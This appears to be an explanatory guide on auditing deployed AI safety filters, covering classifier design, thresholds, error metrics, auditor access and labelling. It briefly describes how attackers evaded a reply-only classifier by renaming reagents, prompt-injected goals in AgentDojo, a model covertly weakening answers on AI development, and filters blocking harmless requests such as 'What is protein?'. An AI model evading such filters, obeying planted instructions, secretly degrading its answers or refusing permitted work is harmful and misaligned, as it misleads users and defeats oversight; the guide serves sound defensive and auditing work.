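# How to audit whether a deployed AI safety filter performs as specified

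## What a safety filter does and what an audit of it measures

A safety filter is a learned classifier, or several in sequence, that acts on an AI system's inputs or outputs to enforce a policy on content or misuse. Companies that offer large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run such filters alongside the model, in addition to training the model itself to refuse. The policy may concern biological weapons, network intrusion, self-harm, or anything else the operator wants to keep out of the system's replies. Every such filter wrongly stops some requests and wrongly lets others through. An audit measures how often each error happens in live use, judged against the specification, which is everything the operator has stated about what the filter should catch, leave alone, cover and do, and how well.

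The default unit of counting is the exchange, meaning one user message and the system's reply. An exchange is violating if the filter should act on it under the specification. All other exchanges are legitimate, even if they are alarming or distasteful.

### What the filter reads and how it reaches a decision

Some filters read only the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A prompt filter cannot catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first paired one with a second classifier that read only the reply. But attackers got the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", so its replies looked harmless to a classifier that did not have the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026)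 therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It assesses the prompt first, then scores the reply in light of the prompt, one batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time, as the model generates it.

The prompt that a filter checks can include much more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. An auditor who has only the users' messages will sometimes find no reason for a block, because the content that triggered it was in a file.

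Filters also differ in how engineers build them. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that engineers have trained further on labelled examples. A probe is an even smaller model that takes as input the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers that model already computes while processing text, so it adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues report that probes were more accurate than prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A third option is to give a language model the written policy and ask it for a verdict. OpenAI released models for this purpose in October 2025, and its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with conventional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from the labels.

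When a filter uses a model that reads the policy at run time, the policy text is part of the filter, and rewording it can change the verdicts the same day. A trained classifier keeps its old boundary until someone retrains it, so an audit may find it still enforcing the previous policy after the operator has published a revised one. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that downloadable classifiers such as ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard come with built-in definitions of what is unsafe. An operator that installs one adopts those definitions, which may not match its own specification.

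Probes and most fine-tuned classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, lightly simplified, the probe computes a raw score *f*(*X*) from the activations *X*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result to between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ. The filter fires when

σ(*f*(*X*) + *b*) > τ

where τ is the threshold. An exchange that scores 0.7 triggers the filter if τ is 0.6 and passes if τ is 0.8, although neither the text nor the classifier has changed. Lowering τ catches more violating exchanges and stops more legitimate ones. Engineers choose the trade in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of both kinds of error on validation data,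 with the heaviest weight on firing at benign traffic. Either way the threshold belongs to the filter, and anyone who tests the same classifier at a different threshold has tested a different filter.

When a classifier scores a reply as it streams, a single score above the threshold stops the rest of the reply, so a long reply has more chances to trigger the filter than a short one. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens to keep one stray token from stopping the reply.

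Safety filters respond to flagged content in different ways. According to Anthropic's help page, a request to Claude Opus 5 that looks like offensive hacking can go to an older model, Opus 4.8, while an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning is blocked outright. Customers who use the programming interface (API) get the automatic switch only if they configure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, for higher-risk uses, classifiers on the model's activations that pause a reply mid-stream while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. In all conversations, a fast topical classifier escalates relevant content to a slower "safety reasoner", which can block it, and accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go to manual review. In a shadow deployment, the operator runs the filter on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them.

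An auditor has to decide which of these outcomes count as blocks before starting to count. A switch to a weaker model is hard to classify because the user gets an answer, but not from the model they asked. It seems reasonable to count the switch as a block unless the specification treats it separately.

### The measures, in one worked example

Suppose that a chat service handles 10 million exchanges a month, of which 1,000 are violating. Its filter is a cascade in which the first stage escalates suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. The first stage escalates 550,000 exchanges, including 950 of the violating ones. The second stage blocks 5,000 of those, including 855 violating ones. The overall escalation and blocking rates are realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues measured about 5.5% escalated and 0.05% flagged when they ran their production system in shadow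 deployment in December 2025. The number of violating exchanges and the figures that depend on it are invented.

| | Violating | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 855 | 4,145 | 5,000 |
| Passed | 145 | 9,994,855 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The 145 violating exchanges in the passed traffic are misses, or false negatives. The 4,145 legitimate exchanges in the blocked traffic are wrongful blocks, or false positives. Five measures follow from the table:

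- Recall, the share of violating exchanges that the filter blocks: 855 / 1,000 = 85.5%.
- Wrongful-block rate, the share of legitimate exchanges that the filter blocks: 4,145 / 9,999,000, or about 0.0415%.
- Precision, the share of blocked exchanges that are violating: 855 / 5,000 = 17.1%.
- Flag rate, the share of all exchanges that the filter blocks, rightly or wrongly: 5,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.05%.
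- Prevalence, the share of all exchanges that are violating: 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01%.

The operator promises in its specification that the filter will have a recall of at least 80% and a wrongful-block rate of at most 0.045%. The filter meets both limits, and would still have met them if it had missed 55 more violating exchanges or wrongly blocked about 350 more legitimate ones.

By contrast, the filter's precision is only 17.1%, meaning that more than four of every five blocks hit a legitimate exchange. But the operator promised nothing about precision, which depends heavily on how rare violations are. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were violating, and recall and the wrongful-block rate stayed the same, precision would rise to about 67%. Overall accuracy is misleading too, because it can make even a useless filter look good. This filter gives the right verdict on 99.957% of exchanges,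 but one that never blocked anything would score 99.99%.

The flag rate deserves particular suspicion because it is the easiest of the five to obtain (the operator reads it off a log) and so appears most often in public claims. If the flag rate is 0.05% and violations are rare, the wrongful-block rate cannot be much above 0.05%, because wrongful blocks cannot outnumber blocks. But the flag rate does not measure recall, and neither does a change in it. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter on its Claude Fable 5 model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model in the company's own testing. Anthropic adds that it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content. Evidence about recall has to come from that second check, since a filter that had become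 worse at detecting violations would also have produced fewer switches.

The auditor in the example can get only the right-hand column of the table and the 550,000 escalations from the logs. To fill in the rest, someone has to judge whether the filter's verdict on each exchange was correct. This is tedious but feasible for the 5,000 blocked exchanges, but the 145 misses are among 9,995,000 passed exchanges, or roughly one in 69,000.

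### Benchmarks, and tests with the filter off

Published safety figures often describe something other than the deployed filter. A benchmark score comes from a fixed set of prompts, and error rates vary widely with the choice of set. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's earlier system, reports that the same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a refusal rate of 0.38% for that system on live traffic. Each figure is correct for the queries it was measured on, and a user who asks advanced chemistry questions all day may well see a rate closer to 26% than to 0.38%. But if a specification sets a rate for the service's actual traffic, the audit needs to measure the rate on that traffic.

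A filter tuned to a given refusal rate on a public dataset can still refuse at a different rate in production. Cunningham and colleagues tuned both their older two-classifier system and their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production, the older system refused 0.073% of queries, almost twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

A benchmark built from real conversations doesn't estimate error rates in live use if the operator picked the conversations for difficulty. OpenAI assembled the test set for its misuse monitor from borderline production cases, conversations its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting error rates describe hard cases, and an auditor can't convert them into monthly counts without knowing how common such cases are.

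Testing a model with its filters off measures only the model's own willingness to refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of one set of adversarial prompts on high-risk biology. It states that it ran these jailbreak evaluations (attempts to talk the model out of its refusal training) without the safeguards used in production, so the 97.3% doesn't measure the classifiers. The same document includes a test by the outside group SecureBio of a safeguarded configuration, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. SecureBio counted both full blocks and replies in which the model declined to engage, so its refusal figure is perhaps the closest to what a user experiences but doesn't separate the filter's effect from the model's.

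To distinguish a filter's block from a refusal by the model, an auditor needs a record of which component stopped the exchange. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, its API returns the stop reason "refusal" in both cases, but a further field names the classifier responsible. A filter can also interfere with evaluations of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its filter refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

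### Who audits, and what they can see

The operator can see the most, because it holds the logs, scores, thresholds and policy, and usually the text of the exchanges. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists refusal systems and logging among the things that internal auditors could cover. The audit team could be in-house, outsourced or mixed, and audits could run anywhere from annually to continuously. The weakness is that the operator is auditing its own work. It may also have incomplete data, because agreements not to retain customer data leave some traffic with no text to sample.

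The contract determines what access a hired third party gets. Security researchers distinguish black-box access (the outsider sends inputs and sees outputs), white-box access (the outsider can inspect the internals) and grey-box access, which falls in between. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends these terms as a shared vocabulary. The private red-teaming firms that attacked Astra's safeguards had grey-box access and were told which stage of the filter had blocked them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the highest technical access that OpenAI gave outside evaluators of an earlier model covered versions with the normal filters, with the filters disabled, and with neither filters nor refusal training. These kinds of access help an outsider attack a filter, but they don't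 provide a sample of live traffic.

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic began to go further by bringing outside evaluators into the company. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces evaluators who will have access comparable to an employee's and whose remit includes testing safeguards, but concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. In October six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, began working there on similar terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they may publish without a company veto, but that customer data is among the few things withheld from them. That exclusion may matter little for most questions about AI risk, but it severely limits an audit of a filter. The promised rates describe customers' exchanges, and an evaluator who cannot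 read them must rely on the operator's labels or on test traffic. Independence is a separate concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

Government bodies have so far worked mostly by agreement with operators. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the American and British government testing institutes, CAISI and AISI, models at every level of protection from none to full, detailed content policies, internal safeguards reports, and direct access to classifier scores. The institutes used this access to find several ways past the filter. These arrangements were voluntary, whereas a regulator with the power to demand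 records could in principle see everything the operator sees, including live traffic.

Outside researchers have the least access. They can send their own prompts through the public product and count how many are blocked, which gives recall and a wrongful-block rate for those prompts only. They cannot measure flag rate, prevalence or precision on live traffic. They also depend on the operator to make blocks visible. Simon Willison recorded on his weblog that Anthropic at first did not notify users when it applied the Fable 5 safeguards that covered frontier language model development. Anthropic later reversed the decision and called it the wrong trade-off. Until then, an outsider counting blocks in that category would have undercounted them without knowing it.

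The auditor in the worked example is a hired third party with better access than most of these arrangements provide. The auditor has the specification, the logs of both stages, the stored text of blocked and passed exchanges, and permission to send test traffic through the live filter.

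## Turning the specification into claims that can be tested

An auditor usually has to assemble the specification from the usage policy, the terms of service, contracts with business customers, the law, and the system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model). Some filters also have a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content that engineers use to generate the classifier's training examples.

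### Gathering the statements

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a good example because so much about its filter is public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the classifiers in its introduction and returns to the cyber classifier in the chapter on hacking. Much later, the coding results include no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. Anthropic's help page for users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, lists exploits, malware and attack tooling as examples of offensive techniques. A programmer who had read only the help page would have no reason to expect a block when asking Fable 5 to reconstruct a lost codebase.

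Some of the statements conflict. According to the card's introduction, the classifiers trigger on topics related to cybersecurity. The cyber chapter more narrowly describes blocks on potentially harmful offensive uses, including those that could also serve defence. According to the help page, Fable 5 can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks. Advice on choosing a strong password is a cybersecurity topic, so blocking it would be correct under the introduction but wrong under the help page. Before measuring anything, the auditor should ask the operator to state in writing which wording governs, so that the operator can't later pick whichever reading makes the result look best.

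A contract can also forbid more than the filter is supposed to catch. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic describes the corresponding classifier as narrowly targeted at frontier work such as pretraining pipelines and chip design. A customer who builds a small competing chatbot may breach the contract even if all their exchanges are legitimate under the filter's specification.

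Laws are harder to use because they seldom describe prompts and replies, so someone has to translate them into rules first. *Poly-Guard* (2025) derives 27 rules from the EU AI Act and scores several filters on each. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. LlamaGuard 2, an open classifier from Meta, averages 0.48, but its scores on individual rules range from 0.05 to 0.82. An auditor who saw only the average would not know that the filter does fairly well on some rules and is nearly useless on others.

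Specifications also change. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it, replacing the description of one safeguard. The auditor should keep dated copies of every document and judge each exchange against the version in force when it took place.

### Five kinds of claim

The next step is to sort the statements into five kinds of claim, which need different tests. The table applies these categories to Fable 5, using the system card and the help page as it stood in October 2026.

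| Kind of claim | Anthropic's statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Offensive cyber techniques; "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries; distillation (using the model's outputs to train a rival); a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development | Which dual-use biology queries belong to the fraction |
| What the filter must leave alone | Routine cybersecurity tasks; the vast majority of AI development and research | How many blocks are too many, given that the help page tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity |
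| Which traffic it covers | Every user request, and everything the model reads | Which version of the classifier runs on each cloud platform |
| What action follows, and how fast | In the apps, a visible switch to a less capable Opus model; on the API, a block with a stated reason | How much of an answer may reach the user before the block |
| How well it works | False positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and model development | Every number |

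The wording on biology makes the filter hard to audit. "A large fraction" describes a set of queries, so a grader can't use it to decide whether a particular toxicology question should trigger the filter, and graders will disagree. The auditor needs either a rule for which queries should trigger it or a list of worked examples from the operator.

Claims about what a filter covers are easy to check but can be forgotten. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, the new version ran first on its own apps and platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Until the update reached those clouds, two customers could send the same biology question on the same day and have it checked by different versions of the classifier. Sending a test request on each platform after each update would reveal such differences. A claim that the filter covers files or stored memory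 needs a test in which the violating text is in the file or the memory and the user's message is harmless.

Claims about the action the filter takes often need several tests as well. If the user turns off automatic switching on Fable 5, a block pauses the conversation. A block mid-stream also leaves the user with part of an answer, and if the specification requires only "a block", it is unclear whether such a block counts as success.

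Some clauses don't need a learned classifier. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. It may not transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, send anything after the user revokes access, or email personal data to an unapproved recipient. Ordinary code can check the first two policies exactly, so a single violation of either shows that the system doesn't perform as specified. Whether a message contains personal data is a judgement, and any classifier will sometimes get it wrong. The third policy therefore needs a permitted error rate, and if the specification gives none, the auditor has no standard to measure against.

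### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose the operator in the worked example had promised only that its filter "robustly blocks harmful requests". No result could contradict this. Even if the filter missed half of all violating exchanges, the operator could argue that blocking the other half was robust enough.

"Harmful" has to become "violating under a named version of the policy". "Requests" has to become a unit, here the exchange. "Blocks" has to settle whether a switch to a weaker model counts. "Robustly" needs a number, and it also hides a question about whose requests the operator has in mind. A testable version might read:

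> In each calendar month, the filter blocks at least 80% of violating exchanges across the app and API combined. The audit accepts this claim if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for recall is at least 80%.

This claim specifies a population (a month's traffic through both channels), a unit (the exchange), a measure (recall), a target (80%) and a level of confidence (95%). A second claim must cap the wrongful-block rate at 0.045% of legitimate exchanges, since a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall. Ray likewise says that anyone who reports on a filter for AI agents must give targets for both misses and wrongful blocks, for instance at most 5% and 10% respectively. A summary score such as AUC, which averages a classifier's performance over all possible thresholds, can't replace these two targets because it doesn't determine the error rates at the threshold in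 use.

The sentence about confidence determines who bears the risk of an inconclusive audit. If the interval runs from 76% to 91%, the data don't settle whether the filter meets the 80% threshold. Under the wording above, the operator has not shown that its claim holds. An operator would probably prefer that the claim stand unless the whole interval lies below 80%. Either rule is defensible, but the parties have to agree on one before they see the data.

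Resistance to deliberate evasion needs a separate claim. A month of ordinary traffic may contain hardly any skilled attackers, so 80% recall on that traffic is weak evidence of how well the filter catches them. Anthropic concludes that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. To test such a statement, an auditor would have to specify who the attackers are, how long they have, what access they get, and what counts as a break.

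The choice of unit can change a result considerably. Anthropic checked the cyber classifiers against ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model tries to exploit flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), but only after 27 turns on average. Counted by attempt, the filter misses almost nothing. Whether the turns before the flag count as misses depends on when the attempt became violating. The early ones may only have involved reading source code, which is legitimate on its own. A specification for long agentic sessions has to define when an attempt becomes violating, or two careful auditors can report very different recall from the same logs.

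Anthropic's launch announcement for the same model, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, used yet another unit, claiming that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. This is equivalent to a flag rate of less than 5% of sessions. The figure helps customers estimate how often the model will switch, but nobody can convert it to a rate per exchange without knowing how long the sessions were and how the fallbacks were spread among them.

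### Specification tests

Before sampling any traffic, the auditor can write a few test exchanges for each clause of the policy and check whether the filter treats them as the clause requires. These exchanges can be modeled on two older test suites. HateCheck (2021) tested hate-speech detectors one function at a time, such as whether they could tell a hateful statement from its negation. XSTest (2023) combined safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, with unsafe questions that resemble them.

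*AdaT$^2$* (2026), a paper on testing conversational agents, defines a boundary as the division a policy condition makes between requests that the agent must handle differently. A boundary test sends a request from one side and checks for the behavior the policy requires there. Which side a request falls on can depend on circumstances as well as wording. In the paper's example, a bank's policy bars the agent from raising a debit card's daily cash limit twice within 24 hours, so an identical request falls on one side before the first increase and on the other side after it. Safety filters have boundaries of this kind too. Anthropic lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for verified access to cyber help on its Opus models. The correct verdict on a request there can therefore depend on who sends it, and a test that records only the prompt's text would be incomplete.

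For a clause that forbids working exploits but permits routine security work, the auditor might write two test prompts that describe the same flaw in some code, one asking for a patch and the other for a program that exploits the flaw. These prompts form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the feature that determines whether the policy allows the request. If the filter blocks both, it is probably reacting to the topic. If it blocks neither, it may not detect the difference. Unrelated examples provide weaker evidence because they also differ in length, tone and vocabulary, any of which might explain the filter's decisions.

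Ray used a benchmark called AgentDojo to build 123 such pairs for agents. The two versions in each pair contained the same action and instruction, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user, who has authority to give it, or from text returned by a tool, which has none. Three language models then scored how risky each version was. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, scored the unauthorized version as riskier in 116 pairs, tied in 6 and scored the authorized version as riskier in 1. A 3-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorized version as riskier in 15 pairs and tied in the other 108, and the smallest model tied in all 123. A score based only on the action's text would be the same for both versions, so the pairs isolate whether a model's score depends on the source of the instruction.

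But these are comparisons of scores, and a filter has to allow or block each input. If the two versions score 0.3 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6, the filter allows both, although the model ranked them correctly. An audit should therefore test pairs at the live threshold and count a pair as passed only if both verdicts are right.

Rewordings test whether the verdict stays the same when the auditor changes something irrelevant to the policy, such as spelling, formality, language or sentence order. These tests need no reference label. If a filter passes a request in English but blocks a faithful Portuguese translation, one verdict must be wrong, and the auditor can tell this without deciding which. When the filter is a model that reads the policy at run time, the auditor can also reword a clause of the policy without changing its meaning. Any verdict that changes as a result depended on how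 the clause was phrased.

Testing only boundary cases would give a lopsided picture of wrongful blocks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open multilingual filter, separates two kinds. A boundary false positive is a block on a safe prompt that shares its topic or vocabulary with something forbidden. A baseline false positive is a block on an ordinary prompt unrelated to any forbidden subject, and it tends to come from poor calibration or accidental patterns in the training data. Fixing each kind requires different training data, so they are worth testing separately, with everyday questions alongside the difficult ones. HaloGuard's developers also train on their own matched pairs. An auditor who reused those pairs would partly be testing what the filter had memorized, so the audit should use new pairs that the operator has not seen.

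Every clause that forbids something should have at least one possible exchange that triggers it, but rules can interact so that one of them never applies. Ray proves that for a sufficiently expressive rule language, no program can decide in general whether a policy forbids anything at all. In practice, an auditor can ask the policy's author for an example of what each clause should stop. If the author can't give one, the clause probably needs rewriting.

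Specification tests show which clauses a filter gets wrong, but they don't measure how often it fails on live traffic, because the test cases are chosen for difficulty. A filter that fails 10 of 100 boundary tests might fail on one legitimate exchange in 10,000.

### What outsiders could have tested on Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026, it handled most restricted subjects by visibly switching to Claude Opus 4.8. The exception was frontier language model development, where Fable 5 would still answer requests itself, but less effectively, according to the system card's original wording as quoted by Interconnects. The methods Anthropic named included changing the prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations that push its behavior in some direction) and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the card,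 but users would see no sign that an answer had been weakened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that the restriction would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic.

An outsider could have tested this only indirectly. The natural comparison was with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights with the relevant safeguards lifted, but only vetted partners had access to it. A researcher without access could have written pairs of programming tasks of similar difficulty, one about training a large language model and the other about a subject such as weather simulation, and scored the answers with automatic tests. A consistent gap over many pairs would have been some evidence of degradation, but the model might also have just been worse at one of the subjects. Because an outsider could not have told from any single answer whether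 the safeguard had acted on it, only Anthropic could check the 0.03% flag rate.

After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard within days. Requests that the classifier flags now fall back to an Opus model, as they do with the other safeguards, with a notice in the apps and a stated reason on the API. An outsider can test nearly all of this by sending requests on both sides of the boundary, seeing which ones switch models, and checking that the notice appears and names the right model. They can't test the claim that the classifier should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research, because it depends on everyone's traffic.

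In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it had originally hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and expect very few false positives. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since an attacker can learn which attempts got through from the same signal that an auditor uses to count blocks. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Any error rate that Anthropic had measured for the hidden version would therefore have been out of date, even though the list of restricted subjects had hardly changed.

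Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on the day after the release triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anyone with an account could have run this test. It shows that the filter could fire on a harmless biology question, but a single question can't show how often it did. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic had retrained the classifier, moved a threshold or made an exception.

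Those three words might not have caused the switch, because Anthropic's checks also cover stored memory and files. A careful outsider would repeat the question several times from a new account with no memory, and record the date, the platform and the full conversation. They would also need to know which document to test the filter against. If the classifiers trigger on topics related to biology, as the card's introduction states, a question about protein falls within the policy. Under the help page's description, which concerns dual-use biology such as virology and toxicology, the switch was clearly an error.

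### Conformance and adequacy

If the specification is clear enough, an audit can measure conformance, meaning whether the filter follows its policy. The policy's adequacy, meaning whether it is a good policy, depends on how one weighs harms against lost usefulness, so people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about it.

Much of the anger over Fable 5 was about adequacy. The critics Goldman quotes objected to the secrecy, and some to the idea that Anthropic should restrict other people's AI research while continuing its own. Willison welcomed the visible switch but would have preferred Anthropic to drop that category of refusals, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have satisfied him.

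Both questions can arise from the same number. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a general test of command-line coding, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. The average score was 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. To assess conformance, someone would have to check which of those trials contained anything the cyber policy forbids. Even if all of them did, a customer might reasonably think that a policy that diverts a fifth of these coding runs is too broad. An auditor who agrees should record that opinion separately from the measured results, because counting these trials as wrongful blocks would silently replace the operator's policy with the auditor's.

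A filter can also be adequate for one purpose and not for another. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that sorts text by categories of harmful content, on two sets of agent behavior. The first was a curated set of 60 labelled tool calls involving risks including payments, personal data, injected instructions and destructive actions. The classifier flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the legitimate calls. The second was AgentDojo, where the violations are goals that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. There it flagged 54% of the violations and 10% of the legitimate tasks.

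This shows how much the detection rate can depend on the class of violation, even when the rate of wrongful blocks hardly changes. It doesn't compare violations the filter was built to catch with ones it wasn't, since Meta's content categories don't match either set. The AgentDojo figure is imprecise because the benchmark has only 35 such goals. Flagging 19 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 70% (calculated here from the counts, not reported by Ray).

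Ray's explanation is that a list of content harms transfers only partly to the policies an agent has to obey. A request to send a file to a certain address may contain nothing harmful and still be a violation because it came from an attacker. Ray notes that the text of several planted goals gives no hint of their origin. Llama Guard 3 received only that text, so it could have applied its own categories without error and still passed those goals. An operator that relies on it to protect an agent needs to include unauthorized instructions as a category in the specification and test for them, because an audit against the filter's built-in categories would miss these failures.

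## Deciding which verdicts were correct

Once the specification is testable, a grader has to apply it to each sampled exchange and decide what the filter should have done. The audit treats this decision, called the reference label, as correct. Every rate in the worked example depends on these labels, and auditors can't detect mistakes in them from the logs. The grader can be a person or a language model, and a large audit will probably need both, because people are slow and models make systematic errors.

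### Labels from people

Reviewers work from written guidelines, which turn each clause of the policy into instructions with examples of what does and doesn't violate it. The guidelines should also settle recurring awkward cases, such as a reply that declines a request and then explains why the requested thing is dangerous. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguarding models that take audio input, had annotators and a model grader label the same 500 responses. The grader marked as unsafe 43 responses that the annotators considered safe, and all 43 were refusals followed by harmless material of this kind.

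Lay reviewers can apply clauses that need no special knowledge, such as those on threats or insults. Clauses on biology or software exploits need specialists, because few lay reviewers can tell whether a laboratory protocol omits a crucial step. It makes sense for experts to relabel a random sample of the lay reviewers' work. If the experts often overturn the lay verdicts on a clause, that clause should go to experts from the start.

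Reviewers should not see the filter's verdict or a label suggested by any model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of model suggestions on 410 annotators. Those who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted so many of the suggestions that their labels shifted toward the model's. When the researchers scored the model against these labels, its F1 rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories. An auditor who showed reviewers the filter's verdicts would likewise be partly measuring the filter against its own output.

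Model suggestions can still be useful after reviewers have judged an exchange themselves. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgement, and in several instances the output identified something they had overlooked. Blinding reviewers to the filter's verdict is hard to do perfectly, because they can tell that a reply was blocked if it stops mid-sentence, even when the auditor has mixed blocked and passed exchanges together.

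Two reviewers should label each exchange independently, at least in a large subsample, and an expert should resolve their disagreements. The expert should also review some exchanges on which they agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. If the filter passed an exchange and either reviewer labeled it violating, the expert should check that label. A sample of 100,000 passed exchanges from the worked example would contain one or two real misses, but a reviewer who wrongly flags one legitimate exchange in 1,000 would add about 100 false ones.

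### Agreement when violations are rare

Auditors usually summarise how well reviewers agree with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of exchanges on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

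Kappa can be misleading when one label dominates. If two reviewers each recognise 90% of violating exchanges and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate ones, with independent errors, they agree 90% of the time on a set where half the exchanges are violating, and kappa is 0.80. On traffic where 0.1% of exchanges are violating, the same reviewers agree 98% of the time, but kappa is 0.07 (calculated here). *Code as a Weapon* (2026), citing work by Feinstein and Cicchetti, explains that chance agreement approaches 1 when nearly everything falls into one category, which leaves little room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures.

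In *SpecEval* (2025), three paid online workers judged each response against a statement from OpenAI's published behaviour rules. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, looked low because most responses complied. The paper therefore compared kappas with one another instead of reading them as absolute scores. On average, model graders agreed with each worker at least as well as the other workers did.

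Raw agreement is no better a guide, since two reviewers who never flagged anything would agree on every exchange. An audit should publish the full table of counts (both flagged, only one flagged, neither flagged) separately for blocked and passed traffic. In the worked example, about 17% of blocked exchanges are violating, so kappa is still informative for that traffic.

### Exchanges that the policy does not settle

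When a clause is as vague as Fable 5's on dual-use biology, two experts can reach opposite verdicts that are both defensible. A form that offers only "violating" and "legitimate" hides this, because each expert has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting reviewers select every label they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option that means both are reasonable.

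Whether the rating form forces people to pick a single answer affects which model grader an auditor trusts. In one experiment, five commercial models rated the toxicity of text. The model that agreed best with people's forced choices performed 34% worse than the model that was selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers.

Suppose the policy in the worked example gives no clear answer on 400 of the 855 blocked exchanges counted as violating. If the auditor keeps counting them as violating, recall is 85.5% and the wrongful-block rate is 0.0415%, so the filter meets both limits. If the auditor counts them as legitimate, recall falls to 455 / 600, or 75.8%, and the wrongful-block rate rises to 0.0455%, so the filter fails both. The auditor should therefore label such exchanges as undetermined, send them to the operator for a written ruling, and apply the ruling to every similar exchange,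 blocked or passed. The operator should rule without knowing whether the filter blocked the exchange. If the operator gives no ruling, the auditor should report the results for both ways of counting.

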